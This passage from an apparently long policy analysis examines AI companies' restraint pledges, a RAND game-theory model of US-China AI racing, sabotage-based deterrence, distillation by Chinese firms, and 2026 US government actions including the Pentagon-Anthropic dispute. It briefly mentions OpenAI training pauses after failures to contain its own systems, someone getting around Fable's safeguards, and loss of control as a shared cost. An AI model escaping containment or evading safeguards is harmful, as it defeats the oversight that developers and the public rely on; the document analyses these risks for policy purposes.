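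Anthropic's own securities filing is better evidence. In the prospectus it made public on 26 October, the company disclosed that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. It first told investors about the delay in the section on risks, beside a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before its shares began trading on 19 November.

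Outsiders cannot tell from the filing how long the delay was, because only Anthropic knew when it had originally meant to start. They also cannot check whether Anthropic follows the 14-day rule, because nobody publishes a record of which research jobs use a new model, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Amodei wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that concern applies to his own rule.

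Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at that day's close. The rise therefore reveals little about what investors thought of the delay, or about whether they punish restraint. Anthropic's stock market listing might help explain why the company talked so much about caution in the autumn. It does not explain well why the company withheld Mythos in the spring, when more revenue would have helped the sale, and it does not explain OpenAI's pauses at all.

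Security needs explain more of this behavior. The six-week delay was partly meant to prevent theft, which would harm Anthropic as well as the public, and both of OpenAI's training pauses followed failures to contain its own systems. OpenAI's disclosures were unusually specific about what went wrong, though outsiders had to take its word for when each pause began and ended. A selfish company would have had some reason to do the same things, so they are weak evidence of conscience. They do show that companies under competitive pressure are sometimes cautious when an accident would hurt the company itself.

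Companies may also restrain themselves to influence regulation. OpenAI's statement of 30 November asks for shared safety thresholds so that careful companies do not suffer commercially. Critics suspect a more self-serving motive. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote that established companies would write the rules for frontier AI and shut out everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when it called for a slowdown.

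A company's private requests are a useful check on its public statements. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws. In his November essay, Amodei asked for much stronger federal powers and said that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind, since it said soon after the leak that it would revise the language on state laws, or it may have asked for more in public than it expected to get.

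Conscience is the best explanation for acts that required a large sacrifice, mainly protected other people and brought the company no obvious benefit. Anthropic's decisions to withhold Mythos and to refuse the Pentagon's terms come closest, but both also improved a reputation that helps it recruit. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained why he believes it can be done, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This promise is even harder to check than a delay because it depends on what Anthropic itself believes.

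On this record, companies dropped promises of restraint more readily than they gave up restraint itself. They removed or qualified commitments that would have bound them whatever their rivals did, but sometimes still slowed down for days or months when they judged it necessary. None has yet accepted a long delay for the public's benefit while a close rival kept going. The next table lists their main promises, the pressures they faced and what they did.

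| Promise | Pressure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights (White House commitments, 2023) | Security costs money, and publishing details can weaken it | 11 of 16 companies had published no evidence of it by the end of 2024 |
| Do not build or release a system whose risks are intolerable (Seoul, 2024) | Rivals with vague policies or none | 12 of 20 signatories had published a policy by late 2025; four leading companies had weakened their pause pledges by mid-2026 |
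| Maintain safeguards on dangerous models (OpenAI) | A rival might release a similar model without them | Added a clause in April 2025 that allows weaker safeguards in that case |
| Halt development at Critical capability (OpenAI, 2025) | Slower growth than Anthropic and large losses | Paused some training for two weeks in August 2026; released Astra to some users by mid-September |
| Pause alone if safeguards fall short (Anthropic) | No matching promise from rivals | Withdrew the promise in February 2026, but held Mythos back until June |
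| Give outside evaluators employee-like access (Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026) | Trade secrets | Gave partial access |
| Slow the pace of progress (several leaders, September 2026) | Frequent releases by close rivals | OpenAI paused for 11 days and cancelled one model; Anthropic and Google kept releasing theirs |
| Delay pretraining until January and wait 14 days before using new models for capability research (Anthropic, November 2026) | American rivals at most a few months behind | Too early to judge |

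## What governments have done, and how rival states might respond

The company leaders who endorsed pacing in September 2026 left the hardest parts to governments, including any enforceable limit on speed and any understanding with China. Analysts model a government either as a developer that chooses how fast its national AI effort moves or as an overseer that sets rules for companies that make their own plans. The developer role is easier to model mathematically, but Washington and Beijing have mostly acted as overseers.

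### Two countries and one AGI

In RAND's model, Abraham and colleagues treat states as developers. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

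A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
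| One accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 54 for that country, 6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If a country puts the danger at 10, it does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. At 30, it does better to hold back if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will too. That threshold is the gain divided by the danger, 24/30, so a country that put the danger at 60 would need to be only 40 percent confident.

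In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that a second reckless project adds no danger to the first, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might. If the second project raised the shared cost by more than 24, a country would hold back even when it expected its rival to accelerate.

They also let the race run over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. If one cheats on an agreement to hold back, both accelerate from then on. Suppose the shared loss is 10, and in each round a country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate, and 5 if it accelerates alone. The countries can then keep holding back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 40 percent. Above that, too few rounds are likely to remain for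 the punishment to deter cheating. Two governments could therefore keep an agreement for years and break it when they came to believe that AGI was near, even if their goals hadn't changed.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that even if the United States and China both came to fear the risk more than they valued being first, they could cooperate only if they had a way to check on each other.

The model assumes that the two countries see the same odds and want the same things. The RAND team notes that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced system. If China thought the country that finished second would get 80 instead of 20, it would gain only 6 by accelerating alone, less than the shared loss of 10, and would prefer that both hold back. The United States would still expect to gain 24 and would accelerate anyway. China could foresee this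 and would accelerate in response, so an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that both countries wanted to race.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could restrain each other without an agreement. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling training runs at first, then by open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

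The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that a state would have to act on uncertain beliefs. It has to sabotage a rival's project before the project becomes decisive, but nobody knows at what point that happens or how close the rival is. Nuclear deterrence is different because the state threatens to respond to an attack that everyone will see.

Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival finished a decisive system. Sabotage would work half the time and bring a loss of 20 units from retaliation, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the project is decisive is above 40 percent. The state initially puts that chance at 10 percent. It then receives an intelligence warning that it would get for 80 percent of decisive projects and 20 percent of harmless ones. Its estimate rises to only 31 percent, so it does nothing. A state that started at 15 percent would reach 41 percent and sabotage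 the project. The rival cannot tell which estimate the state started with, so it does not know what it can safely build.

If the damage from retaliation were only 5, sabotage would be worthwhile whenever a project had more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. States would then attack many projects that were probably harmless, and a developer that expected sabotage whatever it did would have little reason to hold back.

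Defenders of the idea can reply that a cautious state will stay well away from an unclear line. This is plausible for a state that can wait, but less so for one that thinks a rival is about to win. The American record is also discouraging. The United States took years to discover that there was no missile gap, and missiles are easier to count than algorithms. Better monitoring would help. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help, and that the government build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify.

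### Would China slow if the United States did?

Chinese AI development could slow because Beijing decided to slow it, or because Chinese companies had less American work to follow. A ChinaTalk analysis published in December 2026 examines the second possibility. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who drafts, or saves energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same training materials months later for much less, or steal secrets.

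ChinaTalk estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The first figure is close to Epoch AI's average gap between released models. The second starts from an IFP estimate that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how abilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, and ChinaTalk adds a little for the other kinds of drafting.

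The analysis then considers two American policies. The first limits AI development, for example by restricting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. A rough calculation suggests the loss might be modest. If a sixteen-fold difference is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three months.

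| Computing power American companies use for development | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None |

The last column is pessimistic, because Chinese companies would have less to copy as they caught up. But it shows that the conclusion depends on how severe the limit is. A rule that cut American development by half would probably preserve a lead, but one that cut it by three-quarters might not.

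Under the second policy, American companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model for longer before release. This does not slow capabilities, so it is not pacing, and it does not reduce the danger from systems inside the companies. With a six-month delay, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese models to stay the same or widen. To customers, the gap might seem to shrink, because the best American model on sale would be six months older and a Chinese one could match it. Officials who rely on public rankings could then wrongly conclude that the policy had lost the American lead.

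These estimates assume that the relationship between computing power and progress will hold and that China will keep using American models to advance. There is also little evidence on how much distillation helps. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, China will fall further behind even if American companies don't slow down, and delaying releases would deprive it of less. But American companies can hide their models' reasoning more easily than the code those models write, and in September Anthropic said Alibaba was behind a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed largely at software engineering.

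The opposite case starts from how small the United States' lead over China is. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, then head of AI policy at the White House, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Amodei accepts a version of this, since he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. The lead may also be smaller than ChinaTalk assumes. Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese open model was only three months behind the best public American one.

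Automated research is more worrying than any of these figures. The estimates come from years when Chinese companies were following American ones. If a Chinese company automated its own AI research while American companies were under a limit, it would have its own source of rapid progress and much less need to follow anyone. We cannot tell from past data how large a lead would be enough in that case, and many advocates of pacing want limits on automated research more than any other limit.

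Much milder rules would hardly affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes proposals to make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. It calls these "relatively cheap asks". The argument about China is therefore relevant to limits on speed, but people often use it against regulation in general.

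A larger lead might not persuade US officials to slow down either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China is sustained by advantages that matter little at the frontier. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to turn it into computing power. If she is right, a forecaster should not assume that tighter chip controls will extend the US lead and then result in pacing, because officials could keep raising the lead they think they need.

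### What Chinese leaders and companies believe about AGI

Whether Beijing would choose to slow down depends partly on whether it thinks AGI is near and decisive. The heads of Chinese companies often sound like their American counterparts. Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025. In June 2026, Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), replied that it "won't take that long". But Tang had reason to sound confident, because his company is unprofitable and has to keep raising money. He could also believe that China will catch up without believing that AGI will be decisive.

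The Chinese government's conduct suggests different priorities. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a self-reliant chip industry and reduce costs, and China is ahead in physical AI such as robots. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has also effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States had approved for sale, so that Chinese companies would buy domestic ones. A government would be unlikely to turn away computing power if it expected the contest to be decided within a year or two, but it might if it expected to compete for decades and thought Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

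Two other facts support the same conclusion. China has shown no public sign of the national AI merger that the AI Futures Project expected in 2026. In July 2026, Xi Jinping also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI, which would be an odd policy if he thought the next model might be a decisive weapon. His officials may be more worried. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting exports of AI models. This evidence doesn't show what Xi believes in private, and it doesn't rule out a secret project.

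Chinese commentary on the American debate has been suspicious. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, who told the Global Times that talk of slowing down was a way to put pressure on China and that "no company will actually slow down". But OpenAI had begun an 11-day training pause that same week. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's press, so these remarks are better evidence of what Beijing is content to see published than of what its leaders think. If the leaders share this view, an American slowdown would not reassure them much.

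Beijing has already delayed Chinese companies' models once, for reasons unrelated to AGI. In 2023, the companies held back releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The rules mainly concern political content, and companies still have to submit test results and give officials access to a model before releasing it. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the China specialists Matt Sheehan and Kevin Xu expect Beijing to use this system when a Chinese company builds a model that can hack as well as Mythos. Sheehan thinks officials would add tests for hacking, and both expect banks and public infrastructure to be protected before any general release.

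Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the wider pattern "AI safety in parallel". Each country takes precautions because it thinks its own security requires them, whatever the other does. RAND's model cannot represent this, because in it a reckless project harms both countries equally. If part of the harm fell only on the country that built the system, as it would if the system attacked domestic banks, that country would have a reason for caution that did not depend on trusting the other.

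### American policy before and after the 2026 incidents

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. In the order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with laws the administration considered onerous, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*.

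Six months later, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its best product. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

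MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since March, so outsiders could not tell how much of the decision came from fear of the model and how much from hostility to the company. A forecaster would need to know, because only the first motive implies similar orders for OpenAI and Google.

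The summer's hacking incidents changed policy again, though by less. Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Then, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord has four layers: each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and has a committee of independent directors make sure that problems get fixed.

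Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also does not limit the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts that developers would respond to extra safety work by racing harder.

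In October, Trump created a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report, and according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly includes studying whether the law should require AI companies to disclose security breaches. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the task force and the companies agreed to on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Because a missed deadline would be visible, these promises are easier to check than most that the companies have made on their own.

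### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government was both Anthropic's customer and its regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to questions Anthropic asked about how the military was using Claude. According to press reports, those uses included the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials feared that Anthropic might try to restrict the military's use of Claude, and asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without a person's involvement.

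On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal notice followed on 4 March. Rosen (2026), who studies technology policy at Oxford, called the move unprecedented against an American company.

Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, a California court found one designation unlawful and held that the government had punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude, and said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the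 case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse predicts that the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases is a small sample, but forecasters of presidential decisions about frontier AI have even fewer precedents.

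Four days after the Pentagon's victory, Amodei signed the accord beside Trump. One part of the government was removing Anthropic's models as a danger to national security while another was relying on the company to police itself. RAND's model uses a single set of payoffs for each country, which makes it hard to explain both policies.

### Chips and summits

The United States has also both loosened and tightened its controls on chips. In May 2025, Trump said he would cancel a Biden-era rule on exporting advanced chips, and he later approved sales of the H200 to China. On 19 November 2026, his Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

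According to Mint, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips supply another fifth. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next flagship, expected in November, could slip into 2027. If Moonshot, another Chinese company, lost all access to overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in determining whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they cannot, China will slow down in 2027 without any agreement, whether or not the United States does too.

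The United States and China agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

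The new chip rule took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. This seems to make sense if Washington wants a rival that is both weaker and more careful, though it looks contradictory in a model with a single choice between restraint and acceleration. China may find it hard to believe that Washington wants it to be more careful while the chip rule is depriving Chinese companies of computing power.

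### Which moves analysts foresaw

Analysts' most accurate prediction was that fear of China would keep American leaders from agreeing to slow down. No incident so far has changed those leaders' position. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Bessent both repeated it in September, and Trump said of superintelligence that there was "probably not going to" be a second place. Sheehan forecast in July that talks were possible but a binding deal was not, and that has also held up. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that a model with dangerous hacking skills would draw the White House closer to the company that built it.

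The surprises were mostly in how the US government acted and whom it acted against. Few readers of the December 2025 order would have predicted that its author would take a commercial model offline by June, or that the Pentagon would blacklist an American supplier whose model it was using. Chinese policy was also surprising because it contradicted the usual assumption in race models that a state wants all the computing power it can get. The government AI project that Aschenbrenner predicted has not yet appeared.

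Companies can also make surprising decisions, but their main incentives change slowly. A company needs revenue, researchers and a product that is not far behind its rivals', and these needs would remain under a new chief executive. A government's aims depend much more on who is in office and who has the president's attention. Sacks, who thought every month counted, no longer runs AI policy. He is an outside participant in the task force under Clayton, who has pointed to bank and securities regulation as models. Sheehan noted that from April to July, people in Washington kept asking who was in charge. When that is unclear, a forecast of "the government's" beliefs may not describe the beliefs of anyone who makes the decision.

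Public opinion is another influence, though companies feel it less directly. Communities across the United States have opposed data centres because of electricity prices and other local effects. IFP warns that a backlash could produce badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow AI development considerably, even if the officials who imposed it had no view about losing control of AI.

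A single event can also suddenly change a government's policy. Mint links the latest push in Congress for tighter chip controls to the news that an alleged Chinese agent had been close to Nvidia's chief executive, which no model of AI incentives could have predicted. If shocks large enough to change national policy arrive at random and average two a year, roughly the American rate since December 2025, the chance of a year without one is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. That record is much too short to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that a forecaster should expect American AI policy to change within a year while being much less confident about the direction.

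Short timelines would reduce this uncertainty. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, Trump will probably still be president, and forecasters can study how he has responded to earlier shocks. If it arrives after January 2029, they will have to forecast how a president who has not yet been elected will respond.
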